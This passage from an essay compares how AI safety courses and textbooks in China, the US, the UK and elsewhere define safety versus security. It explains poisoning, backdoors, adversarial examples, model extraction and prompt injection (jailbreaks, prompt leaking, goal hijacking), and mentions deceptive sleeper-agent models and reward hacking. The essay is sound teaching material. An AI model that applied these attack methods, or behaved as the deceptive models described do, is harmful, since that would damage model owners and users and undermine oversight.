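# How AI safety textbooks and courses in different countries define the problem

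## What is compared, and what "safety" and "security" mean in each language

AI safety is the usual English name for research and teaching about the harms artificial intelligence can cause and how to prevent them. Universities, publishers, charities and governments teach it in many countries, and they disagree about what the problem is. *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety* (Jiang, Ma and Wu, 2025), a graduate textbook from Fudan University in Shanghai, explains how attackers corrupt, fool and steal models and how engineers can defend them. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, begins with catastrophic risks, those that could harm a whole society or humanity, and ends with governance. Apart from an introduction to machine learning, the two books have no chapter in common.

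The comparison covers university courses for credit, textbooks, independent training programmes and teaching by states. Textbooks cross borders more easily than courses, often in translation. Independent programmes offer weeks or months of reading and research, mostly outside degree courses and with charitable funding. States train their officials, write school curricula and try to raise AI literacy, the knowledge that ordinary users, staff or officials need to use AI sensibly. A national label such as "the Chinese definition" refers to where a set of materials comes from, though most of the definitions are taught in several countries.

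### Five questions to put to a course

Few syllabuses explicitly define safety, so readers have to infer the definition from the lecture list, readings and assignments. They can do this the same way for every course by asking five questions.

- What comes to harm? It may be a model, a company's data, a user, a minority, a state or the human species.
- Who or what causes the harm: an attacker, a careless designer, an institution, the AI system itself?
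- When does it happen? Some courses deal with systems already in use, others with systems that nobody has built yet.
- What counts as a solution? An algorithm with a measured success rate is one kind of answer, and a statute or an audit is another.
- Who must act: engineers, companies, regulators, ordinary users?

The same questions can be applied to one-sentence definitions. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote several in *What Is AI Safety?*, including two that describe problems so different that a student could do excellent work on one without addressing the other. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues, whose paper set much of the field's early technical agenda, wrote of "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". This definition describes a present problem caused by designers' mistakes, which engineers must address by designing better, but it doesn't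 specify who or what is harmed. David Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that sufficiently advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species", which describes a future threat to humanity caused by the systems themselves.

### How developers train a model, and where harm gets in

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word or word fragment, a program measures the error, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a vast number of these predictions, the model has absorbed grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, along with whatever else the text contained. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both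 hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the properties of the text they learned from.

Developers then fine-tune the model, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences. People or other models compare outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Preferences are useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In deployment, users send inputs to a model whose weights usually no longer change, and the developer adds standing instructions and filters that screen inputs and outputs.

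Things can go wrong at each stage. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. An attacker can also give a finished model an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Reward hacking can happen without an attacker, when a model scores well on the training signal without doing what its designers meant the signal to measure. Much work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is about this gap between signal and intention.

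A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what means, and to whom. In research on attacks, it specifies an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These details matter because a defence that works against someone who sees only a model's answers may fail against someone who has stolen its weights. The term also covers harms without an attacker. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both signed, acknowledges both when it refers to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

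### Safety and security in English

By a fairly old convention in English-language engineering, "safety" concerns harm without an attacker and "security" concerns harm by an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defends that convention for AI with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she adds a checksum, a short number that a public formula computes from the message. Bob repeats the computation and compares the results. Random noise will rarely alter the message and the checksum so that they still match. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum for it, so that Bob's test passes. To detect such tampering, Alice needs an authentication code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have.

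Eve and noise can both alter a message, but the remedies differ because Eve reacts to the defence and noise does not. The distinction matters in teaching because a student who learns to test a self-driving car in fog has not yet learned how to deal with someone who studies the test and plans around it. Lin and colleagues make this distinction by defining AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

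Some misuse doesn't clearly fit either definition. Under these definitions, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting patient is a safety failure, and one that writes malicious code after a prompt injection (text planted in the input to override the system's instructions) is a security failure. But suppose a user asks a model with no safeguards for help with a weapon, and it complies. The user intends the harm, so it is hard to call the harm an unintended outcome, and nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an intergovernmental review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted such a case as a safety issue because its definition of safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". It defined security only as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks.

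Other writers define one term as part of the other. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), written for engineering and policy teams who deploy AI agents, defines safety as the overall aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes and security as protection against adversaries that serves this aim. A lecture on how users talk chatbots out of their restrictions could therefore fit equally well in a safety course or a security course. The most useful way to sort lectures is still by whether the harm involves an attacker, provided that misuse has its own category.

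### One Chinese word for both

Chinese computer science has long used a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes that scholars and engineers write *anbao* (安保) for security and keep *anquan* mainly for safety. Laws and standards would keep their established titles. This is a large exception, because laws and standards are among the texts that foreigners most often translate.

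*Anquan* also has a political sense. Chinese uses the same expression, *guojia anquan* (国家安全), for national security and state security. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of political terms, explains that this includes protecting the Communist Party's rule against domestic and foreign threats. So *anquan* in a title may refer to accidents, hackers or the stability of the state, and sometimes to all three.

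Translators of the Chinese word *anquan* have to choose between "safety" and "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation as *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, and the translators wrote "security" the first time and "safety" the second. They had faced the same choice with an earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). TC260 is China's committee for information security standards, and "security" there is also *anquan*. Wasil and Durgin call the requirements that the committee issued in 2024 "Security Requirements". Neither choice is a mistake, since no single English word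 suggests everything in the passages they quote, which include a ban on content that incites the subversion of state power and a warning about models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

Translations of reports from one state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, show how the choice between "safety" and "security" has changed. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" throughout the passage on public fears about AI, even when discussing Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's worries, which have little to do with hacking. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, used "safety/security" for a 2025 report from the same academy, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. That report covers both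 software vulnerabilities and "value alignment lapses". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also uses the double form where the meaning is ambiguous, and a single word where the context makes it clear.

Translating *anquan* as "safety/security" is awkward, but choosing only one of the English words can prejudge a comparison. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how American, European and Chinese documents turn AI into a security matter. Its table of Chinese terms lists *anquan* first, with 196 occurrences, and translates it only as "safety". A reader who saw only the English column would think the Chinese documents were discussing safety, even though the study is about security.

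The Fudan textbook has "Safety" in its English title, but nine of its eleven chapter titles contain "Security", including "AI Security Basics" and "Model Security: Backdoor Attacks", and none contains "Safety". The publisher's description uses both words for the same material. By the English convention, almost the whole book is about security, which a reader couldn't tell from the title.

### French, German and Japanese

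German, like Chinese, has one word for both safety and security, *Sicherheit*, so a course called *KI-Sicherheit* may be about either. Engineers who need the distinction add a qualifier (*funktionale Sicherheit*, functional safety; *Informationssicherheit*, information security) or borrow the English words. French has two nouns, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but industries use them differently. In nuclear power, *sûreté* is the prevention of accidents. In civil aviation, *sécurité* is the prevention of accidents, and *sûreté* is protection against hijackers and bombs. For AI, French writers commonly use *sécurité* for both.

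The Japanese word *anzen* is written with the same two characters as the Chinese *anquan*, but in everyday use it more often means safety than security. Computer security is called *sekyuriti*, an English loanword, while national security is *anzen hoshō*, literally "guarantee of safety". The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute uses another loanword, *sēfuti*, in its name instead of *anzen*. Japanese titles therefore distinguish the two fields more clearly than Chinese ones do, though a translator who works from the characters alone may still confuse them.

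### Two institutes change their names

A government can choose between the two words where its language has both, and in 2025 two governments dropped "safety". On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, explains the change as a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

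The earlier record makes that hard to accept in full. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes the institute's former account of "safety-relevant properties", which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, along with psychological effects on users and influence on democracy. Loss of control remained a concern after the change of name. Ten days later, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) warned that risks may come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves". "Security" in the British name therefore covers more than threats from attackers, so the engineering convention can't be used to interpret it.

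The American change followed on 3 June, when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, and to guard against what it calls burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It does not mention loss of control, although a search for backdoors could find some of the same behaviour. Carvao (2025) argues in an opinion piece that the new name marks a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The centre's task list mostly supports his reading, but it still includes testing models for dangerous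 capabilities.

The two governments made similar formal changes but ended up with different definitions. Britain still counts the system itself as a possible cause of harm, while the American statement names foreign states and their products instead.

### The Safety Conception

Because labels are a poor way to sort the material, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of the field by its purpose is a useful alternative. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size, date and kind of harm make no difference, so work on biased hiring software and work on human extinction both count. Some research on AI and values does not count because it concerns something other than harm, such as whether a government may legitimately hand a decision to an algorithm,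 or openness as a good in itself.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most researchers would probably accept this definition but then apply a narrower one. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people think they are using, from the operative concept, which actually governs how they use the word. Their evidence for a gap between the two consists of quotations. The Wikipedia article on AI safety opens with accidents, misuse and other harms, then describes the field as "particularly concerned with existential risks". A 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this usage the Catastrophic Conception. They find that some writers restrict the term further by treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and reducing them. Taken strictly,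 that view would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license large training runs.

Quotations show that a usage exists but are weak evidence of how common it is, and counts of published papers provide some evidence of that. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and confirmed 2,182 of them as safety research. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This fits the philosophers' complaint, but only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) deal mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker) and alignment training make up 72%. Researchers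 may introduce the field by describing possible catastrophes, but their safety papers at these conferences are mostly about the behaviour and internals of models.

Both percentages need careful interpretation. Silva deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety that classes most work on social bias as ethics, which lowers the 11% figure. And a paper on alignment training may be motivated by a fear of catastrophe that its abstract never mentions. Similarly, a syllabus can cover extinction in the first lecture but use image classifiers in every assignment, so the assignments deserve at least as much attention as the introduction.

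In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stay within one camp, safety or ethics. However, they assigned the camps by keyword, and by that measure 51% of the authors with two or more papers had published in both.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should adopt the broad definition, partly because it explains what unites work as different as anomaly detection and arguments about power-seeking. They also argue that a research community that considers only future catastrophes, or only engineering methods, excludes some useful projects without weighing them, and so tends to prevent less harm. Some readers will worry that catastrophic risk would lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would keep as much priority as it deserves,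 though they suspect this is less than it has now.

This argument is persuasive against arbitrary exclusions, but it depends on being able to compare how much harm a bias audit and a study of deceptive models each prevent. Fields have boundaries partly because nobody makes such comparisons well.

Fearnley and Habli come closest to a published reply, though they discuss the paper without trying to refute it. They start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars, aircraft and industrial control, which defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the meaning of safety in AI has undergone "concept creep", a psychology term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. It has expanded outwards to new kinds of harm and downwards to milder ones, such as low mood after long use of a chatbot. The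 dispute over whether algorithmic bias or human extinction is the true core of AI safety is therefore between two concerns that safety science did not originally include.

Fearnley and Habli decline to judge whether the broader meaning of "safety" is progress. It may help people manage risks together that they used to treat separately, but it may also leave the word with little meaning. They cite the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the Bletchley summit that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They think even an imperfect boundary helps settle who is responsible for what and which methods apply.

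In a comparison of courses, the Safety Conception is more useful for selecting material than for settling what counts as AI safety. It covers a textbook on poisoned data, a seminar on discrimination and a fellowship on loss of control, and the five questions then distinguish between them. However, some of the material it includes, particularly on rights and justice, is meant to do more than prevent harm.

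### What public course materials leave out

Nobody has a full list of AI safety courses, and those with public syllabuses are a skewed sample. Well-funded universities are more likely to put complete syllabuses online, and courses in English are easier for outsiders to find and read. These courses also draw on much the same English-language papers, so a sample of them probably makes countries look more alike than they are.

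The problem of scale is largest in China. Zou (2026) reports in *Universities cater to AI study demand*, a *China Daily* article, that more than 600 Chinese universities had launched undergraduate AI programmes by 2026, up from 35 in 2018. A few dozen readable syllabuses would cover only a small fraction of these programmes, and many course pages require a campus login, so the comparison has to rely on textbooks and official documents instead. But a printed textbook takes years to write and favours settled techniques with exercises, whereas a course website can include last month's papers. Some of the difference between a Chinese textbook and an American reading list will therefore come from the medium.

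Even a complete syllabus is a plan, and the lectures may depart from it. It lists topics, readings and perhaps hours, but does not record what the teacher skipped, what the students argued about or how seriously the class took a topic such as extinction. Syllabuses also go out of date quickly in this subject. Jin Li, the president of Fudan University, said in April 2026 that AI models change every few months and that what is popular today may be obsolete tomorrow. If a topic has several weeks, a problem set and a share of the final mark, that is good evidence that the course teaches it, but a topic's absence from a public page is much weaker evidence that the course leaves it out.

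## Safety as protecting data and models from attackers

Under one widely taught definition, an AI system is safe when nobody can corrupt, deceive or steal it. The concern is that attackers will target the models, or the data behind them, in systems already in use. Engineers are responsible for protecting these systems, and a solution is a defence whose success rate they can measure. Courses and textbooks that use this definition cover a fairly small set of attacks, often drawn from the same papers.

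### Eleven chapters from Fudan

The Fudan textbook by Jiang and colleagues, published in Chinese in 2024 and in English in 2025, is for graduate students in computer science, AI and software engineering. Its first three chapters introduce AI and its security problems, the basics of machine learning, and the basics of AI security. Seven of the eleven chapters, 4 to 10, cover attacks and defences. Data, adversarial examples and backdoors each have a chapter on attacks followed by one on defences, and chapter 10 covers extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries. The last chapter discusses future prospects.

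The book pairs attacks with defences, so a student who reads about a threat usually reads about a remedy soon after. This pairing may also affect which threats the book includes, since a harm with no known defence would have nothing to be paired with.

In *人工智能安全* ("AI Security"), a lecture at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, Ji Xiaoyu (冀晓宇) uses handwritten digits to introduce much the same attacks. Ji asks whether someone could have maliciously labelled an 8 in the training data as a 6, whether a little added noise could make the classifier read an 8 as a 6, and whether a person who keeps querying the classifier could work out its parameters or even the images it learned from.

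### Poisoned data and backdoors

One of Ji's examples of data poisoning is a spam filter that keeps learning from new mail. An attacker with no access to the filter or its labels sends ordinary messages from an address on the filter's blacklist. The filter labels them as spam because of the address, and at its next update it learns to treat ordinary wording as a sign of spam. It then begins to block legitimate mail.

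Poisoning of this kind makes a model generally worse, and it works best on older methods. Ji gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between groups of examples. Changing a single training example moves the boundary markedly. Deep neural networks tolerate some bad examples but also memorise them, which makes backdoors possible. For example, an attacker might add a small dot to images of a handwritten 6 and label them 1. A network trained on both these and normal images still reads an ordinary 6 correctly, but it reads a 6 with a dot as a 1. In *BadNets*, a 2017 experiment that recurs across these courses, the trigger was a sticker such as a yellow square, and a network with the backdoor misread a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

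Ordinary testing will not find the backdoor, because it measures accuracy on clean images, where the model performs well.

The simplest defence is to remove suspicious examples from the data and retrain the model. Ji acknowledges that an attacker who knows the filter can design around it, for instance by making the poisoned examples look less like outliers, and that cleaning lowers accuracy even when nobody has attacked. Backdoors have one legitimate use, as watermarks. An owner can train a model to give a particular wrong answer to a secret trigger, then try the trigger on a competitor's model to see whether it is a copy.

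### Adversarial examples

In a slightly simplified version of the notation in Ji's lecture, an attacker starts with an image x that a classifier C labels correctly and looks for an adversarial example, an image x′ such that C(x′) differs from C(x). The distance between the two images must stay below a limit so that a person will not notice the change. In the standard illustration, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint noise is added.

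It may seem odd that a change too small to see can have such a large effect. A linear model shows how this happens. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs: it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, and its weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.01 raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the output the same way, by 0.001 on average, and the total is

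1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

If the model decides by whether its output is above or below zero, this is enough to reverse any decision where the output is within 1.0 of zero. Random noise of the same size does far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and the noise raises or lowers each input at random, the output typically moves by about 0.03. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows, and an ordinary photograph has far more than 1,000 inputs.

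Deep networks often behave as though they were linear over very small changes to the input. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015 and Ji teaches, uses this behavior. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error, and then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that does. This is the best attack on the linear model but only a quick approximation for a deep network, where attackers can improve on it by taking many smaller steps.

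An attacker needs access to the model's weights to compute a gradient, and security researchers call this white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. Digital noise must also still work after a camera captures it, and Ji spends a good part of the lecture on ways round that problem. One 2016 study fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Ji's group aimed sound waves at the motion sensor in a camera's image stabiliser, which made the stabiliser blur the picture and the software that processed it misidentify what was there.

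### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The best-known defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Written as a formula, adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training input, y its correct label, L the model's error, and δ a change in which no entry is larger than a set limit ε. The inner part is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change that does most damage to the current model. The outer part is the defender's problem, which is to choose weights that make even this worst case as mild as possible. The two alternate, so the model always trains against attacks on its latest version.

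For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution, in which the worst change moves the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 1.0 in the example above. Training can counter this by separating the two classes by a wider margin or by shrinking the weights. A deep network has no such formula, so the usual procedure is projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps that increase the error and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. Ji cites models that Aleksander Madry's group trained this way. The lecture uses a simpler formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, a weighted average of the error on the clean input and the error on the same input after a single gradient-sign step. This trains the model against a weaker attacker.

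Each extra step in the inner loop of adversarial training requires another pass through the network, and the finished model is usually somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. The model also resists only the kind of change it was trained on, so a model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone sticks a bright patch in one corner.

### Extraction

An attacker can copy a model without seeing its weights by sending it queries and training a new model on the answers. If the linear model returns its raw score, an attacker can set every input to zero to learn the constant term, if there is one, and then set each input to one in turn, with the rest at zero, to work out its weight. With 1,000 inputs, 1,001 queries are enough to recover the model exactly. Real models are harder to copy, but in a 2016 experiment that Ji describes, the copies reached almost 100% agreement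 with several traditional classifiers.

Extraction also helps with other attacks, because an attacker without the weights can build a copy, construct adversarial examples against it and try them on the original. These examples do not always work on the original, and Ji asks the students why.

Other attacks use queries to learn about the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so a very confident answer about a patient's record suggests that the record was in the training set. If the model concerns a particular disease, that alone may reveal the patient's diagnosis. In model inversion, an attacker who knows a person's name starts from a random image and keeps adjusting it until a face-recognition model is confident that it shows that person. This can recover a likeness of the person. A provider can make these attacks harder by returning only the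 top label, hiding confidence scores, altering outputs slightly or watching for unusual patterns of queries. Ji judges that restricting the output makes an attack harder but doesn't remove its cause.

### How the Zhejiang lecture changed

Thirty of the 109 slides in Ji's 2024 version already covered language models. They were added to older material, which goes back to a 2005 paper on spam filters. Most of the old attacks reappear with a chatbot as the target. Poisoning, for instance, now means planting false text on websites that a developer will later collect for training.

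The new attack is prompt injection, which Ji divides according to what the attacker wants. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to produce forbidden content. In prompt leaking, the attacker extracts the developer's hidden instructions. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the model's task, so that a program meant to correct spelling prints whatever the attacker chooses. Ji illustrates jailbreaking with four chatbots that each produced a plan to destroy humanity. Ji uses these plans only as evidence that a filter failed, whereas a course on catastrophic risk might ask whether a system could carry one out.

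Alignment appears in one line of the lecture, as the last step in training a language model.

Ji's 2025 version is almost the same as the 2024 version. The 2026 version adds twelve slides, two on tampering with cameras and ten on robots controlled by language models. In one example, a person tells a robot to wave so that it touches the face of someone half a metre away, and the robot's model issues commands to walk forward and wave at face height. In another, a printed patch makes a robot reach for a knife after it was told to pick up a carrot. In a third, electromagnetic interference with a robotic hand's touch sensors leads to a broken vase. Several of these examples come from papers by Ji and colleagues, so the lecture reflects work from Ji's own laboratory as well as the wider field.

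The potential harm has grown from a misread digit to bodily injury, but the threat model is the same, since every robot case involves an attacker. The list of harmful things a jailbroken robot might say includes discrimination, incitement, crime and "reactionary" speech (反动), a political category that fits the wider sense of *anquan*. The eleven slides on defence are the same in 2024 and 2026. They cover poisoning, adversarial examples and extraction, but include no defence specific to prompt injection.

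### Fang Binxing's division of the subject

Chinese teaching had a broader scheme before any of these lectures. In 2020, Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, published the textbook *人工智能安全*, which established a three-part division of the subject. Fang's English volume, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, uses the same division. "AI for security" means using AI to protect networks and other systems, "AI security" concerns weaknesses in AI itself, and "AI safety" concerns the harm that AI may do to people and things around it.

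The Fudan textbook and the Zhejiang lecture develop the middle category. *AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the English volume, calls it "AI intrinsic security" and looks for weaknesses in five places: data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. A framework is the software library developers use to build a model, and it can have ordinary programming bugs. The chapter's category is wider than the Fudan title, which names only data and models, but an attacker can exploit a weakness in any of the five.

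Fang also gives a good deal of space to the "AI actant", a term for an AI system that acts in the world, along with methods for assessing such systems and a "safety hoop" to restrain them. These topics concern control of the AI system itself, so a Chinese student who starts from Fang's division learns that protection from attackers is one part of the subject.

A later Chinese work, also called *人工智能安全*, lists Fang's textbook second in its bibliography, directly after a government think tank's white paper. The 81 entries include standard papers on adversarial examples and backdoors. They also include Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which is about keeping control of machines, and a paper on stopping AI systems from tampering with their own reward signal.

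### An undergraduate course and a student contest

Xi'an Jiaotong University teaches the subject to undergraduates. Lin Chenhao (蔺琛皓, 2025) announces a course for spring 2026 in *人工智能安全与对抗* ("AI Security and Adversarial Methods"), and the university's *Teaching Information* shows that it also ran a year earlier, alongside courses on data security and on network and information security. The last word of the title, *duikang*, means confrontation with an opponent. A title is thin evidence of what students learn, but Lin's research also deals with attacks on AI. Lin's *Selected Publications* include a 2025 evaluation of defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that fool object-detection systems.

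A contest is better evidence of what students must be able to do because it scores them. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's guide to the second national-style AI security contest for university students, *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), describes a final on 22 August 2026 with up to three teams from each university.

The guide lists data poisoning, backdoors, model inversion, privacy theft, copyright abuse and prompt injection as threats. It lists finance, electricity, low-altitude aviation, manufacturing, medicine and smart cities as the industries at risk. It cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the interim rules on generative AI services as its legal basis, and adds the Copyright Law for watermarks.

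In one scenario, someone paints a mark on a pylon, and an inspection drone with a backdoor mistakes it for a landing pad and flies into the power line. In another, poisoned records cause a grid operator's model to underestimate a city's peak demand by 30% just before a heatwave, and the operator has to cut power to some districts.

The tasks are much narrower. Teams edit the code of three programs, and a platform scores them automatically. In the first task, the platform poisons a share of a data set, say 10%, and the team's program must find the poisoned items. The second program must stop an attacker from reconstructing training data, and the third must detect watermarks in a model's output. Each task has its own leaderboard, and a team's best scores add up to its total. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's guide describes the poisoning score as the proportion of poisoned data that a program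 finds. It mentions no penalty for flagging clean data, although a filter that discards good data is a poor defence.

### The same definition in Boston and Liverpool

*AI Security and Privacy* (Oprea, 2025) describes a similar course outside China, CY 4100 at Northeastern University in Boston, whose description includes "a variety of adversarial attacks" on AI models. The autumn 2025 calendar moves from evasion (another name for attacks with adversarial examples) to poisoning, membership inference, prompt injection and jailbreaking, and then to the security of agents, coding models and reasoning models. *BadNets* is on the reading list, as it is in Hangzhou. A project counts for half of the mark (40% for the report and 10% for the presentation), and presenting a research paper counts for another 20%.

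The readings for one session, "LLM safety alignment", cover training models from human feedback and from written principles. The session comes between those on jailbreaking and those on defences against it, which suggests that Oprea treats alignment largely as a barrier that attackers try to break. A few readings go beyond this view. One finds that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it. Another, *Sleeper Agents*, describes deceptive models, trained for the study, whose hidden behaviour persists through safety training. The course lists it under poisoning, but researchers who worry about misaligned goals also read it.

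At Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, Vasanta Chaganti expects seminar students to identify threat models for deployed systems and to reproduce a classical attack of their choice from the same family of attacks that the Fudan chapters cover.

Like the Fudan book, the Liverpool textbook, *Machine Learning Safety* (2023) by Xiaowei Huang, Gaojie Jin and Wenjie Ruan, uses "safety" in its title for much of the same material. It teaches adversarial attacks as a way of finding weaknesses and adversarial training as a way of reducing them. Between these topics it covers formal verification, which tries to prove that no permitted change to an input can alter the answer. For the linear model above, the proof takes one line: if the score is larger than 1.0, no change of 0.01 per input can reverse the decision. The computation is far harder for a deep network, and exact methods soon become too slow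 as networks grow. Huang and colleagues also discuss environmental noise, so their book covers some failures that nobody intended.

### Why the definition suits cybersecurity departments

Many of the people who teach this definition work in computer security. The Zhejiang lecture is one topic in a course on the security of the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections). Lin Chenhao belongs to a school of cyberspace security. Fang is honorary president of a cyberspace institute at Guangzhou University and chairs a standards association's committee on network and information security. Official guidance also comes from this field. Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues (2020) wrote *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework"), a guide for companies, under the direction of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau and with partners that included Baidu, Tencent and the security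 firm 360.

The Fudan textbook is a partial exception. Jiang and Wu work largely on images and video, and Jiang's group developed early poisoning and backdoor attacks on video recognition systems. Adversarial examples became widely known through image classifiers, so computer vision is a second source of the definition.

Cybersecurity teachers sort problems by their own field's categories. Ji classifies attacks by whether they break confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that information security has traditionally protected. Extraction breaks confidentiality because it reveals weights or data. Poisoning breaks integrity because it changes the model, and may also break availability if it makes the model useless. Ji places adversarial examples under availability, reasoning that the model no longer works normally, though many security researchers would call a wrong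 answer a failure of integrity.

### Harm without an attacker

A company might screen job applicants with a model that has learned from the company's past decisions to reject women. Even if the model is confidential, its data is intact and the service is always available, it does harm every day. The same can be true of a model that has learned reward hacking. Neither case involves an attacker, so a course that defines safety as protection from attackers does not cover them. In Lin and colleagues' terms, such a course teaches AI security but not AI safety.

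Ji's 2026 slides list "bias and unfairness attacks" among the threats that language models add. Someone can provoke a model into biased answers, but most bias comes from the training data without any attacker being involved. Because the lecture has headings only for attacks, it has to describe bias as an attack too.

Teachers who define safety in terms of attackers can reasonably reply that their problems are measurable and their defences testable. A class can agree on how far an input may change, run an attack and count the errors. Two groups who disagree about a defence can settle it in an afternoon, but they can't do the same when they disagree about whether future systems will seek power. Measurable results also allow the Shanghai contest to rank teams automatically.

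However, these numbers measure a defence only against the attacks that someone has tried. A technique called defensive distillation once appeared to cut the success rate of adversarial attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In a 2017 paper that Oprea makes required reading, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded every time. The contest has the same weakness, because its platform runs a default attack that does not adapt to the teams' code. Formal verification avoids this problem by covering every change within the limit, but someone still has to choose the limit.

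Defending against attackers also gives some protection against accidents. An attacker looks for the worst case, so a model that withstands every change of up to 0.01 will also withstand random noise within that limit. This does not protect against other kinds of accident. Adversarial training makes a model keep giving the answers labeled correct when its inputs are altered, even if the labels are unjust or the objective is wrong.

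Some teachers address this gap by teaching other topics alongside attacks. *Safety of Large Language Models*, a graduate course at BIMSA, a mathematical research institute in Beijing, covers adversarial attacks, hallucination (in which a model states falsehoods with no attacker involved), and methods for aligning models with human intentions and values.

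## Safety as making AI systems pursue what people intend

The developers of the hiring model that learned to reject women wanted it to find good employees, but they trained it to repeat past decisions, which it does well. Alignment courses treat such failures as the central problem in AI safety. The system itself is the source of the harm because it competently pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

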